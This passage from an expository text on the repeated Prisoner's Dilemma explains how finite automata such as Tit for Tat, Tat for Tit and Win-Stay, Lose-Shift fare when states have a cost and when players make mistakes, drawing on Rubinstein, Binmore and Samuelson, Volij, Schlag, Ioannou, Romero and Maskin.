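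The objection is weaker against claims about the direction of change. Axelrod's strings, Miller's automata and Ioannou's automata have very different neighbours, and Ioannou's model has no crossover, but in all three models cooperation first fell and then recovered as reciprocators spread. García and van Veelen's proof that a neutral mutant can open any equilibrium to invasion does not depend on how the strategies are written. They conclude that the level of cooperation depends more on mutation than on the players' cognitive abilities, while the instability remains in every case.

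Their proof requires that the necessary mutants can arise. In a model with only Tit for Tat and Always Defect, Tit for Tat has no neutral mutant, and in long matches defectors can replace it only through a very unlikely run of luck. The proof also doesn't establish how long a population spends in cooperation and in defection, which depends on the mutation scheme. A percentage of cooperation from a single scheme is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the run with another.

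## What each extra state costs: equilibrium with a price on complexity

In most of the models so far, keeping an unused punishment state does not lower an automaton's payoff, so a population keeps or loses the state by chance. If every state lowers the payoff, selection removes unused states. Economists' results on how much cooperation then remains range from full cooperation to none, depending on small differences in their assumptions.

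A complexity cost is a penalty, however small, for each state an automaton has. In Rubinstein's model the penalty applies in every round to every state, whether or not play ever reaches it. Players first compare long-run average payoffs and prefer the automaton with fewer states only if these are equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. This is the weakest possible complexity cost, since a player will accept any number of extra states for even a slightly higher average payoff.

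### Why two Tit for Tat players are not in equilibrium

Even this cost is enough to undo Tit for Tat:

1. Two Tit for Tat players cooperate in every round and average 3. Neither ever enters the defecting state.
2. One of them drops that state and becomes Always Cooperate. The average is still 3, with one state instead of two, so the player prefers the change.
3. The other player can now switch to Always Defect and average 5.
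4. The first player then also does better with Always Defect, which averages 1 where Always Cooperate averages 0.

Step 2 already shows that the pair is not a Nash equilibrium. The same argument applies to Grim Trigger and any other pair that cooperates from the first round, because each player could cooperate throughout with a single state. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused states to the decay of institutions and human abilities that people don't use regularly.

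Step 2 assumes that players do not think ahead. In *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (Chen 2010), by contrast, a player simplifies an automaton only if nobody could then gain by deviating. Two Grim Triggers are in equilibrium by this standard, because the only one-state automaton that does as well against Grim Trigger is Always Cooperate, which the other player would exploit. Chen's rule makes sense for people who choose deliberately, but not for evolution. Among Tit for Tat players, a mutant that saves a state spreads even though it later lets defectors in.

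### Why the players must change their moves together

Rubinstein and Abreu worked out which pairs of automata can be in equilibrium when states are costly. If the opponent's automaton has m states, a player needs at most m states for a best reply, enough to track the opponent's current state and make the best move for it. Any further states would add cost without raising the payoff, so in equilibrium both automata have the same number of states.

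Suppose that the second player cooperates in rounds 5 and 9, while the first player cooperates in round 5 and defects in round 9. The first player's automaton must be in different states in these two rounds, because each state has only one action. The second player needs only one state for both rounds, since its next state can depend on the move the opponent has just made. The second player can therefore use fewer states than the first, which is impossible in equilibrium.

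So if one player's move differs between two rounds, the other's must too. A match can therefore contain only the outcomes CC and DD, or only CD and DC. This excludes many of the folk theorem's patterns, including the earlier three-round cycle in which one player always cooperates and the other defects twice. But the effect is particular to small games. Lee and Sabourian (2004) point out in *Complexity and Efficiency in Repeated Games with Negotiation* that in some repeated games with more actions, complexity costs do not rule out any of the folk theorem's payoffs.

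### Why cooperators must open with defection

Full cooperation is still possible in Rubinstein and Abreu's model, but only after a few rounds of defection. A proof by van Veelen and García shows why. When an automaton plays its own copy, both always make the same move, so in each round both get 3 or both get 1. The proof considers an automaton that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects in such a match, and looks at the state in which its opponent has the worst prospects.

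If play reaches the worst state from another one, both players must have cooperated in the round before, because a player's prospects worsen after earning 3 and improve after earning 1. An opponent who defects in that round gets 5 instead of 3. The automaton cannot punish this by moving to a worse state, since it was about to enter its worst state anyway. The opponent therefore gains by defecting, and the pair is not in equilibrium. The exception is an automaton that starts in its worst state and returns there only after a deviation, and such an automaton must open with defection.

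Rubinstein's 1986 paper rules out this exception as well. In its version, a player can replace the automaton at any point in the match, so players drop a state needed only for the opening once the opening is over, which removes the threat. Players must then either defect forever or take turns exploiting each other.

Turn-taking survives because both players regularly use its punishment state. Suppose two automata each have a cooperating state and a defecting state, and they start in different states. Each automaton always leaves the cooperating state after one round, but leaves the defecting state only if the opponent has just cooperated. The match runs DC, CD, DC, CD, and each player averages 2.5. If one player stops cooperating, the other stays in the defecting state and both get 1. Uneven turns also work, as long as each player averages more than 1.

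Counting states also leaves out the effort of watching the opponent. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, include it by counting the transitions between states as well. Between two automata with the same payoff and number of states, a player prefers the one with fewer transitions. In equilibrium each player can predict the other's moves, so each state needs only one transition out of it. But such an automaton ignores its opponent, and the best reply to it is to defect in every round, so the only equilibrium left is permanent defection.

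| What players care about besides payoffs | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nothing (folk theorem) | Any repeating pattern that gives each player at least 1 |
| Number of states, with one choice before the match (Rubinstein and Abreu) | CC and DD in any proportion after opening defections, or CD and DC |
| Number of states, with changes allowed during the match (Rubinstein) | Permanent DD, or CD and DC |
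| Number of states, then number of transitions (Banks and Sundaram) | Permanent DD |

### Tat for Tit against three opponents

The simplest automaton that can cooperate after an opening defection is Tat for Tit. It starts in state d.

| State | Action | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | D | d | c |
| c | C | c | d |

These are its matches against a copy of itself and the two one-state automata, with its own move first:

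| Opponent | Outcomes | Average of Tat for Tit | Average of opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tat for Tit | DD, CC, CC, CC, … | 3 | 3 |
| Always Cooperate | DC, DC, DC, DC, … | 5 | 0 |
| Always Defect | DD, CD, DD, CD, … | 0.5 | 3 |

When two copies meet, they use state d in round one and state c from then on. Dropping either state leaves a player with Always Defect or Always Cooperate. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift has the same two states but starts in state c, so two copies of it enter state d only if one makes a mistake.

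An automaton that drops the cooperating state must earn less than one that keeps it. Write T for the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Against Tat for Tit, Always Defect alternates between P and T, so it averages (T + P)/2. Tat for Tit averages R against a copy of itself, so it resists Always Defect only if 2R > T + P.

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides of this inequality equal 6. Always Defect then earns the same long-run average against Tat for Tit as Tat for Tit earns against its copy, and it needs one state fewer, so two Tat for Tit players are not in equilibrium. In a match of 200 rounds, Always Defect earns 600 points and Tat for Tit earns 598. Several studies in this literature use payoffs that make 2R larger than T + P. In Rubinstein's paper T is 3, R is 2 and P is 0, so 2R is 4 and T + P is 3. Lowering T from 5 to 4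 in the usual payoffs would also be enough, because Always Defect would then average 2.5 against Tat for Tit.

With the usual payoffs, a longer opening solves the problem. Take a three-state automaton that cooperates only after its opponent has defected twice in a row, and that starts over whenever the opponent defects later:

| State | Action | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
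|---|---|---|---|
| a (start) | D | a | b |
| b | D | a | c |
| c | C | c | a |

Always Defect now gets 1, 1 and 5 in every three rounds, an average of 2.33. Two copies of the automaton defect twice and cooperate from then on, so each earns 596 points in 200 rounds, four fewer than Tit for Tat earns against a copy of itself. No two-state automaton can earn 596 against the three-state one, because two states are not enough to defect exactly twice and then cooperate while the opponent keeps defecting.

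The three-state automaton also works in short matches. If another round follows with probability δ, cooperating in state c is better than defecting when δ + δ² is more than 1, which means δ above about 0.62. Van Veelen and García found the same pattern with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which 2R also equals T + P: no automaton that opens with a single defection can be in equilibrium with its copy, but automata with two or more opening defections can.

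### Binmore and Samuelson's order of comparison

Equilibrium requires only that no player wants to change automata. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, asked which automata a population would keep when mutants appear. Always Defect is not stable under their modified definition of evolutionary stability.

If the score includes the number of states, then under the ordinary definition of evolutionary stability, that number affects how the mutant and the resident compare when each plays the resident. Binmore and Samuelson compare the number of states only if the mutant and the resident earn equal payoffs both against the resident and against the mutant.

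| | Ordinary definition with states in the score | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Compare first | Average payoff against the resident | Average payoff against the resident |
| If tied, compare | Number of states | Average payoff against the mutant |
| If still tied, compare | Average payoff against the mutant | Number of states |

Suppose a Tit for Tat mutant enters a population of Always Defect. In an endless match against Always Defect, both strategies average 1. Under the ordinary definition, Always Defect then wins because it has one state and Tit for Tat has two. The modified definition compares their payoffs against Tit for Tat before it compares their numbers of states. Tit for Tat averages 3 against itself, while Always Defect averages 1 against it, so Tit for Tat can invade and its extra state is never considered.

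Tit for Tat is not stable under the modified definition either. It and an Always Cooperate mutant both earn 3 against themselves and each other, so the definition favors the one with fewer states, which is the mutant.

Tat for Tit is stable under the modified definition if 2R > T + P. A mutant can then average at most 3 against it, and only by eventually cooperating in every round, in which case Tat for Tit also averages 3 against the mutant. Two copies of the mutant cannot average more than 3 against each other, so the mutant never wins the second comparison. A mutant that ties both comparisons has at least two states, because neither one-state automaton averages 3 against Tat for Tit. Tat for Tit has two states, and the modified definition allows the resident to have as many states as the mutant.

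Binmore and Samuelson also proved a general result, that only utilitarian outcomes are viable, meaning those with the highest total payoff for the two players. With the payoffs here, that is steady cooperation. For a population with a single resident automaton, the reason has two parts:

- The resident can't have any unused states. A mutant without those states would play exactly as the resident does, tie in every payoff comparison and win on the number of states.
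- If the resident has no unused states, it has no punishment in reserve. A mutant can make one unexpected move early in the match, see which state the resident goes to, and then play on as the resident's own copy would from there. The odd move does not change the long-run average, so the mutant ties with the resident. But two such mutants recognise each other by it and cooperate from then on. If the residents average less than 3 together, the mutants do better.

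The early move is a handshake, and it works because losing a few points does not matter in an endless match. Binmore and Samuelson extended the result to populations in which several automata coexist.

### Volij's case for Always Defect

Volij's *In defense of DEFECT* (2001) keeps Rubinstein's preferences but returns to the ordinary definition of stability. Always Defect is then the only evolutionarily stable automaton, the opposite of Binmore and Samuelson's result. It is stable because every other automaton either earns a lower average payoff against it or earns the same average with more states.

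No automaton other than Always Defect is stable. Always Defect exploits Always Cooperate, and for any resident with two or more states, the unreactive mutant described earlier is still neutral because it has as many states and so the same complexity cost. The resident and this mutant are not stable as a group either, because Always Defect can invade the mutant.

The disagreement is about how a player weighs a very rare payoff gain against a very small complexity cost. Suppose a share ε of a large population plays Tit for Tat, the rest plays Always Defect, and each state in an automaton reduces its payoff by k points per round. Before this reduction, Always Defect averages 1 against everyone, while Tit for Tat averages 1 against defectors and 3 against other Tit for Tat players, for an overall average of 1 + 2ε. Tit for Tat has two states and Always Defect has one, so Tit for Tat does better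 if 2ε is larger than k. If k is 0.01, Tit for Tat needs more than half a percent of the population.

The ordinary definition keeps the cost fixed and makes the mutants as rare as necessary, so the cost always exceeds the gain from meeting other mutants. The modified definition treats the cost as smaller than any such gain, however rare the mutants are. Which definition describes a population better depends on its size and the real cost of a state. In a population of 100 with k = 0.01, two Tit for Tat players are enough to outearn the defectors, since each gains 2 points per round in one match out of 99.

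Volij expresses the difference in terms of preferences. Under the ordinary definition, a player values each match, including the cost of states, and then averages over the possible opponents. This is how economists usually describe choice under uncertainty. Under the modified definition, a player averages only the game payoffs and considers the cost of states afterwards.

According to Volij, such preferences can change abruptly when the population changes only slightly. One automaton in Volij's example has three states and cooperates until the opponent has defected twice. Another has two states, starts by defecting and cooperates forever once the opponent has cooperated. Two copies of the two-state automaton defect against each other forever, while the other pairings end in steady cooperation. If even one opponent in a million is the two-state automaton, the modified preferences favour the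 three-state one, but if none is, they favour the two-state one. When only these two automata are available, the three-state one is therefore stable by the modified definition, although any player in a population of them would gain by switching. This means it is not a Nash equilibrium, whereas an ordinary evolutionarily stable strategy always is.

Volij also models how the population changes over time. In each period, every player samples fewer than half the population and switches to a best reply to that sample, choosing at random among equally good ones. If the number of states is limited, the whole population ends up playing Always Defect with probability one. When everyone plays the same automaton, no best reply needs more states than that automaton, and at least one best reply ignores its opponent. Once chance has brought everyone to an automaton that ignores its opponent, Always Defect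 is the only best reply. The mutation scheme doesn't affect this result, though it strongly influenced the earlier simulations. But the players calculate exact best replies, which is the kind of rationality that evolutionary models are meant to avoid assuming.

Volij reports a result by the economist David Cooper that, if the cost per state is small enough, automata meeting the weaker condition of neutral stability can still reach almost any average payoff from full defection to full cooperation. Van Veelen and García extended this to matches that may end after any round, and confirmed that all the cooperative automata are still open to indirect invasion through the unreactive mutant.

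### Schlag and the toothless copies

The definitions above do not describe how a population changes over time. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, points out that Binmore and Samuelson did not connect their definition to any such process. Schlag uses the replicator dynamics, the same kind of differential equations that Toupo and colleagues later used for their limit cycles. In Schlag's model, each state has a fixed cost, and another round follows with probability δ < 1. The example has payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, so 2R is larger than T + P.

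Schlag looks for sets of population mixtures that are asymptotically stable, which means that a population stays close to the set after a small disturbance and eventually returns to it. If any small group of mutants may appear, the only such set that contains a population in which everyone uses the same automaton is the one consisting of Always Defect alone.

Tat for Tit fails because of a neutral mutant that Binmore and Samuelson called toothless. It opens with defection, also exploits Always Cooperate, and cooperates with its own copy and with Tat for Tit from round two on. But once it cooperates, it never stops, whatever the opponent does. A third automaton can take advantage of this. It defects in round one, goes on defecting until the opponent defects again, and only then cooperates. The next table gives the scores of the three (row against column) for matches of 100 rounds on average,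 leaving out the cost of states:

| | Tat for Tit | Toothless | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tat for Tit** | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| **Toothless** | 2.97 | 2.97 | −0.99 |
| **Exploiter** | 2.96 | 4.95 | 2.94 |

Tat for Tit and its toothless copy score equally until the exploiter appears, so the toothless share can drift upwards. The exploiter loses slightly against Tat for Tit but gains much more against toothless automata, so it spreads once toothless automata make up about half a percent of the population. This is an indirect invasion, like those that remove Tit for Tat.

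However, Schlag argues that the assumption behind this result is too strict. In the replicator dynamics a strategy's share can shrink towards zero but never reaches it, so a population will usually contain a few of the mutants that entered earlier. If a few exploiters are always present, they gain whenever toothless automata become too common, and reduce their number before they spread further. The mixtures of Tat for Tit with a small share of toothless copies are then stable as a set.

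Under this weaker requirement, and with a further condition on the payoffs, Schlag finds that Always Defect and Tat for Tit (with its look-alikes) are the only single automata that belong to stable sets when matches are long and the cost per state is low. Always Defect is the less robust of the two, because an ever smaller group of Grim Triggers can displace it as matches get longer and the cost per state falls, while the set around Tat for Tit keeps its ability to recover.

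Schlag and Volij therefore agree that Tat for Tit is not protected against an arbitrary sequence of mutants. Schlag gets a positive result by changing which mutants are present, and Binmore and Samuelson get theirs by changing when the number of states counts. Both results also require 2R > T + P for Tat for Tit itself to survive.

### What simulations with costly states found

van Veelen and García proved that Always Defect is evolutionarily stable whenever states have a cost. But their simulated populations did not stay there when the cost was low. They moved among automata with different levels of cooperation, much as they had without any cost. If a state costs 0.001 points per round and everyone earns about 1, a Suspicious Tit for Tat mutant among defectors scores only 0.1 percent less than the residents. In a population of 100 it still spreads by drift almost as easily as a neutral one,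 and can then let in cooperators.

Larger costs can undermine cooperation. Ho (1996), in *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information processing costs*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve automata in a finitely repeated game, starting from a population that mostly defected. Without costs, the automata came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when Ho penalised automata for their size, but not when the penalty was for each switch between states.

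The difference between Ho's penalties fits Rubinstein's argument. A penalty on size applies to Tit for Tat's punishment state in every match, whereas a penalty on switching applies only when a player has to carry out the threat, because Tit for Tat never switches states against another cooperator.

Selection can keep the punishment state despite a cost per state if some of the population defects. If a share z always defects, the punishment state gains Tit for Tat about z points per round, as in the earlier example, and costs k, so selection keeps it as long as z is larger than k. With one defector in a population of 30, this holds for costs up to about 0.03 points per round. At higher costs, Always Cooperate replaces Tit for Tat, and defectors can then spread.

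Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations show what evolves when extra memory carries no penalty. His strategies were tables of responses that at first depended only on the opponent's last move. One kind of mutation doubled a table by copying it, which let the strategy look further back without changing how it played. Later mutations could make the two halves different. Longer tables repeatedly took over, between long quiet periods, until strategies with 16 entries, which use both players' moves in the last two rounds, came to dominate. Lindgren's players also made occasional mistakes, which led to histories that error-free cooperators never reach and so allowed selection to favor keeping the extra entries.

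## Errors: which automata survive mistakes

Mistakes like those in Lindgren's simulations also do damage, because an automaton that retaliates will sometimes punish a partner that defected only by mistake. Mistakes can help or harm cooperation overall, depending on how often they occur and how quickly the two automata return to cooperation afterwards.

An automaton makes an implementation error when it plays the opposite of what its current state prescribes, and a perception error when it misreads its opponent's move. Ioannou gives these errors the probabilities ε and δ. An automaton responds only to the move it perceives, so an implementation error by its opponent and a perception error of its own have the same effect on its next state, and the two cancel if they occur in the same round. The chance that an automaton perceives a different move from the one its opponent's state prescribes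 in a given round is therefore e = ε + δ − 2εδ, or 3.92 percent when both error rates are 2 percent.

### Why Tit for Tat falls to 2.25

Suppose two copies of Tit for Tat, A and B, are cooperating when A defects by mistake in round 3.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | 3, 3 |
| 3 | D (mistake) | C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 5 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 6 | C | D | 0, 5 |

The two keep taking turns defecting until another error occurs, each averaging 2.5 per round. If that error turns a defection into cooperation, both cooperate again. If it turns cooperation into defection, both defect and earn 1 in every round until there is another error.

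The long-run average follows from each player copying the other's last move. A's move in round 10 copies B's move in round 9, which copied A's move in round 8, and so on back to the start. The match is therefore two separate chains of copies, one starting with A's opening move and the other with B's. Each copy is reversed by mistake with probability e. After n copies, the move in a chain is cooperative with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ, which approaches one half as n grows for any error rate between 0 and 100 percent. Since the chains are independent, the four outcomes become equally likely, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

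The error rate affects only how fast this happens. With both errors at 2 percent, the chance of cooperation moves halfway to ½ every eight or nine rounds. With one wrong signal in 10,000, moving halfway takes about 3,500 rounds, and two copies of Tit for Tat average about 2.99 points per round in a 200-round match.

### How Win-Stay, Lose-Shift recovers

Now let A and B play Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, and let A misread B's cooperation in round 3 as a defection.

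| Round | A | B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C | A receives a false defection and changes its action |
| 4 | D | C | B receives a real defection and changes its action |
| 5 | D | D | Both receive a defection and both change |
| 6 | C | C | Cooperation resumes |

Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, points out that this recovery takes only two rounds if no further error occurs. An implementation error disrupts cooperation for one round longer. If A defects by mistake, its state does not change, so it cooperates in the next round just as B starts to defect. The outcomes are DC, CD, DD and then CC. A player using the memory-one version of the strategy takes its own mistaken move into account and skips the CD round.

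In both cases, the two automata switch actions in the same round after mutual defection, whereas two copies of Tit for Tat keep defecting.

Errors therefore separate automata that scored the same without them. As the error rate approaches zero in an endless match, the average payoffs (row against column) approach these values:

| | Always Defect | Always Cooperate | Tit for Tat | Grim Trigger | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
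|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Defect** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Tit for Tat** | 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| **Grim Trigger** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Win-Stay, Lose-Shift** | 0.5 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 3 |

A single wrong signal makes Grim Trigger defect for the rest of the game. When both error rates are 2 percent, two copies playing each other cooperate for only about 13 rounds on average.

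Errors make Tit for Tat vulnerable to Always Cooperate, which is otherwise a neutral mutant that can spread only by drift. When players make mistakes, Always Cooperate earns 3 against Tit for Tat, but Tit for Tat earns only 2.25 against itself, so selection helps to remove the punishment state.

Among copies of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, by contrast, Always Cooperate earns half of what the residents earn, because once an error puts a resident into its defecting state, it keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates. Selection therefore keeps the defecting state. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is vulnerable to Always Defect, which earns 3 against it, the same as the residents earn with each other. The residents do better than Always Defect only if 2R > T + P, and with the usual payoffs the two sides are equal.

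### Romero's equilibria with unreliable signals

Romero looked for the pairs of automata that are in equilibrium when each player receives a private signal of the other's move that is wrong with probability ε. The payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + L for exploiting a cooperator and −L for being exploited. If the automata have at most two states, the Prisoner's Dilemma has only two equilibria that survive small changes in the payoffs. Both players always defect, or both play Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which is an equilibrium only if L < (1 − 2ε)³.

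Without errors, this condition is L < 1, the same as 2R > T + P in this game. With errors in 5 percent of signals, L must be below 0.73, and with errors in 10 percent, it must be below 0.51. Errors lower the average payoff of two cooperating partners, so a smaller temptation is enough to make defection worthwhile.

Romero proved a more general requirement for automata with any finite number of states. When errors are rare, two automata in equilibrium must spend almost all their time in patterns of play that give each player as much as any repeated sequence of moves could earn against the other's automaton. Against Tit for Tat, the best such sequence is to keep cooperating. Two copies of Tit for Tat both cooperate only a quarter of the time, so they are not in equilibrium.

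The proof constructs a better reply that plays the best sequence until an unexpected signal arrives. It then plays a fixed series of moves chosen so that the opponent's responses reveal which state the opponent is in, and leads the opponent back to the best pattern. Such an automaton can need many states. Romero's players find it by exact calculation, which evolving populations do not use.

Evolutionary simulations have also favoured Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, let probabilistic strategies evolve and found its success unexpected. Romero also cites an experiment by Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski in which 70 percent of the human players fitted the strategy better than Tit for Tat. The test looked at what people did after defecting against a cooperator, when Win-Stay, Lose-Shift defects again and Tit for Tat cooperates. Always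 Defect also defects again, so this test alone cannot distinguish people who follow Win-Stay, Lose-Shift from those who always defect.

### Ioannou's error treatments

Ioannou's five main treatments set both error rates at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 percent. Average payoffs differed significantly between the treatments and were lower where errors were more common. Further treatments used other rates or only one type of error. The next table gives the number of runs, out of 30, in which Always Defect prevailed.

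| Error rate | Both types | Perception errors only | Implementation errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 3% | 22 | 11 | 5 |
| 4% | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| 10% | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| 20% | 29 | 27 | 26 |

Always Defect wins half the runs at an error rate of 2 percent with both types of error, just below 3.9 percent with perception errors alone, and 5.3 percent with implementation errors alone. At error rates above 50 percent, Always Cooperate wins in the treatments with implementation errors, because the errors turn most of its moves into defections.

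Always Defect's wins increase fairly gradually around the 2 percent error rate that Ioannou describes as a threshold. It won 2 of 30 runs at 1.5 percent, 6 at 1.8 percent, 9 at 1.9 percent and 15 at 2 percent. With so few runs, the jump from 9 to 15 could easily be chance.

Ioannou suggests that Always Defect wins half the runs at a lower error rate in the combined treatment because two sources of uncertainty add randomness. By the formula for wrong signals, two error rates of 2 percent give a wrong signal 3.92 percent of the time, almost the same as the 3.9 percent at which Always Defect wins half the runs with perception errors alone.

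Implementation errors are less harmful than perception errors for a given rate of wrong signals. Ioannou's explanation is that perception errors do not affect Always Defect, whereas implementation errors make it cooperate now and then, which reduces the gain from exploitation. Average payoffs were also lower with perception errors alone than with both types at the same rate. Defectors who misread each other still earn exactly 1 per round, but defectors who sometimes cooperate by mistake earn a little more.

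Which remedies can work depends on the type of error. Contrite Tit for Tat, as Ioannou and Nompelis describe it, responds to its own mistaken defection by accepting the opponent's retaliation and cooperating until the dispute is over. This works for implementation errors but not for perception errors, because a player who has misread a move does not know there is anything to be contrite about. Ioannou's automata cannot use this remedy for either type of error, because their transitions depend only on the opponent's move and not on their own.

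As errors became more common, the automata had fewer accessible states, answered cooperation with cooperation less often, and answered defection with defection more often. Ioannou concludes that simple strategies do better when errors occur and that errors provide cover for opportunistic defections. But Always Defect has one state, never answers cooperation with cooperation, and always answers defection with defection. As it wins more runs, all three averages move in the observed direction, even if the remaining cooperators don't change. The fall in complexity is therefore partly, and perhaps mostly, due to the spread of Always Defect.

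### Getting in and staying in

Always Defect's success at 2 percent is surprising, because Tit for Tat beats it easily in Ioannou's own calculation. The calculation considers 30 players who use one strategy or the other, with each player also meeting its own copy. These are the average payoffs at two error rates, which apply to both types of error:

| Players using Tit for Tat | Tit for Tat, 2% | Always Defect, 2% | Tit for Tat, 20% | Always Defect, 20% |
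|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| 15 | 1.64 | 1.13 | 1.79 | 1.93 |
| 29 | 2.21 | 1.20 | 2.22 | 2.27 |

At an error rate of 20 percent, Always Defect is ahead in every mixture. At 2 percent, a single Tit for Tat player is almost level with the 29 defectors, and two Tit for Tat players are ahead of the defectors.

A lone mutant benefits from the match against its own copy, as it does without errors. Tit for Tat earns 2.25 in that match but only 1.02 against each defector. Without that match, a lone Tit for Tat player would earn 1.02 while the defectors earned 1.06, and Tit for Tat would need three players instead of two to outscore them.

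The calculation leaves out the other strategies, and Tit for Tat probably loses because of them. With both errors at 2 percent, Always Cooperate earns 2.87 points per round against Tit for Tat, so it spreads among Tit for Tat players. Selection stops the spread only when Tit for Tat has fallen to about 11 percent of the population. A rare defector then earns about 4.5 points per round, while the rest of the population earns about 3.

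Other automata resist unconditional cooperators but have trouble getting started. One is the three-state automaton from the discussion of complexity costs, which cooperates only after its opponent has defected twice in a row. The long-run averages below assume that both errors occur at a rate of 2 percent.

| Resident | Against its own copy | Always Defect against it | Always Cooperate against it | Copies needed among 30 to outscore Always Defect |
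|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 1.21 | 2.87 | 2 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 2.81 | 2.97 | 1.53 | Not possible |
| Three-state automaton | 2.67 | 2.32 | 0.19 | 15 |

Tit for Tat can enter a population of defectors but cannot keep out unconditional cooperators. The three-state automaton keeps out both Always Cooperate and Always Defect, but it cooperates with defectors in about a third of rounds and cannot spread until it makes up half the population. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cannot keep out defectors with these payoffs. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, Always Defect would earn 2.48 against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, less than the 2.75 that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift would earn against itself.

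Stable cooperation may therefore need two steps, in which Tit for Tat displaces the defectors and a more robust automaton then displaces Tit for Tat. Romero reports such an effect in a model by Imhof and colleagues, where either Always Defect or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift prevails, depending on the payoffs. Adding Tit for Tat widens the range of payoffs for which Win-Stay, Lose-Shift prevails.

In Ioannou's model, mutation may disrupt the second step. When Ioannou raised the mutation rate from 4 percent to 8 or 12 percent per element, Always Defect did much better. Most random changes to a complex cooperative automaton damage it, while changes to the unused entries of Always Defect have no effect.

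More generous strategies can also shorten feuds, but they can score less than their opponents. Ioannou describes a 1991 tournament with random shocks, run by Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout, in which Tit for Tat came eighth out of 13. The winner, Nice-and-Forgiving, cooperated as long as its opponent's rate of cooperation stayed above a threshold, and it returned to full cooperation before its opponent did. It had the highest total score even though it scored less than its opponent in every pairing. The strategy that came last outscored every opponent it met. Ioannou doubts that such generosity would last in other environments, since it invites exploitation.

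### Why Miller's cooperators fared better

Cooperation survived in Miller's populations even though the program misreported 5 percent of moves. In Ioannou's treatment with only perception errors, also at a rate of 5 percent, Always Defect won 24 of 30 runs.

Some differences between the models can't account for this. Miller's automata have more states, but that made no difference when Ioannou tried it, and Miller's shorter matches should, if anything, make cooperation harder. Ioannou's main treatments include implementation errors and Miller's do not. This explains part of the contrast between their overall conclusions, but the gap remains when both models have only perception errors.

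The way each program produces new automata is a more likely cause. Miller's genetic algorithm includes crossover, while Ioannou's uses only mutation. Ioannou's tests with higher mutation rates show that this part of the design affects the outcome. The two studies also report different measures. Ioannou counts which automaton won each run, while the figures for Miller's model describe average payoffs and the traits of whole populations. Running Ioannou's program with crossover and fewer mutations would show how much each difference matters.

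### How errors can protect cooperation

Errors also let selection act on mutants that would otherwise be neutral because they differ from the resident only after histories that never occur without errors. If errors occur at a steady rate, every finite history eventually occurs, so a mutant that responds worse than the resident to any of them loses points.

*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that when players sometimes make mistakes, a strategy that does not randomise can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Always Defect and a modified version of Tit for Tat both meet this condition.

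Ordinary Tit for Tat does not survive mistakes. Suppose two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. If the other retaliates, they take turns defecting and each averages 2.5 per round. If it ignores the mistake, both earn 3 per round from then on, so retaliation is not the best response at that point.

Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin reached the stronger conclusion in 1990 that mistakes favour cooperation in particular. Maskin's *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (2009) illustrates the argument with an example in which the payoffs are 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. Everyone alternates together between cooperating and defecting, and anyone who breaks the pattern causes permanent defection. The players average 1, half of what full cooperation would give them. If nobody makes mistakes,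 no mutant can do better, because breaking the pattern brings 0 in every later round.

Mistakes break the pattern anyway. Suppose a mutant behaves like the residents until the first mistake, then cooperates once in the next round. If the other player also cooperates in that round, the mutant cooperates from then on. Otherwise it defects for good. Against residents, the extra cooperative move barely lowers the mutant's average payoff in a long match. But after the first mistake, two mutants earn almost 2 per round while two residents earn 0, so the mutant spreads.

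The proof, as summarised in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (Bernergård, 2010), applies this idea to any strategy with finitely many states. Such a strategy must have a worst history, after which its prospects are lowest. If two players following the strategy then earn less than they could together, a mutant can use that history to signal and switch to cooperation. A stable strategy must therefore cooperate even after its worst history, apart from a few rounds that do not affect the long-run average. Its prospects at the start are at least as good, so it must cooperate from the start too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only strategies that cooperate almost all the time and punish briefly.

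Grim Trigger and Tit for Tat are therefore excluded. Maskin's example of a stable strategy cooperates in the first round, and afterwards cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. This is the memory-one form of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Maskin's payoffs satisfy 2R > T + P.

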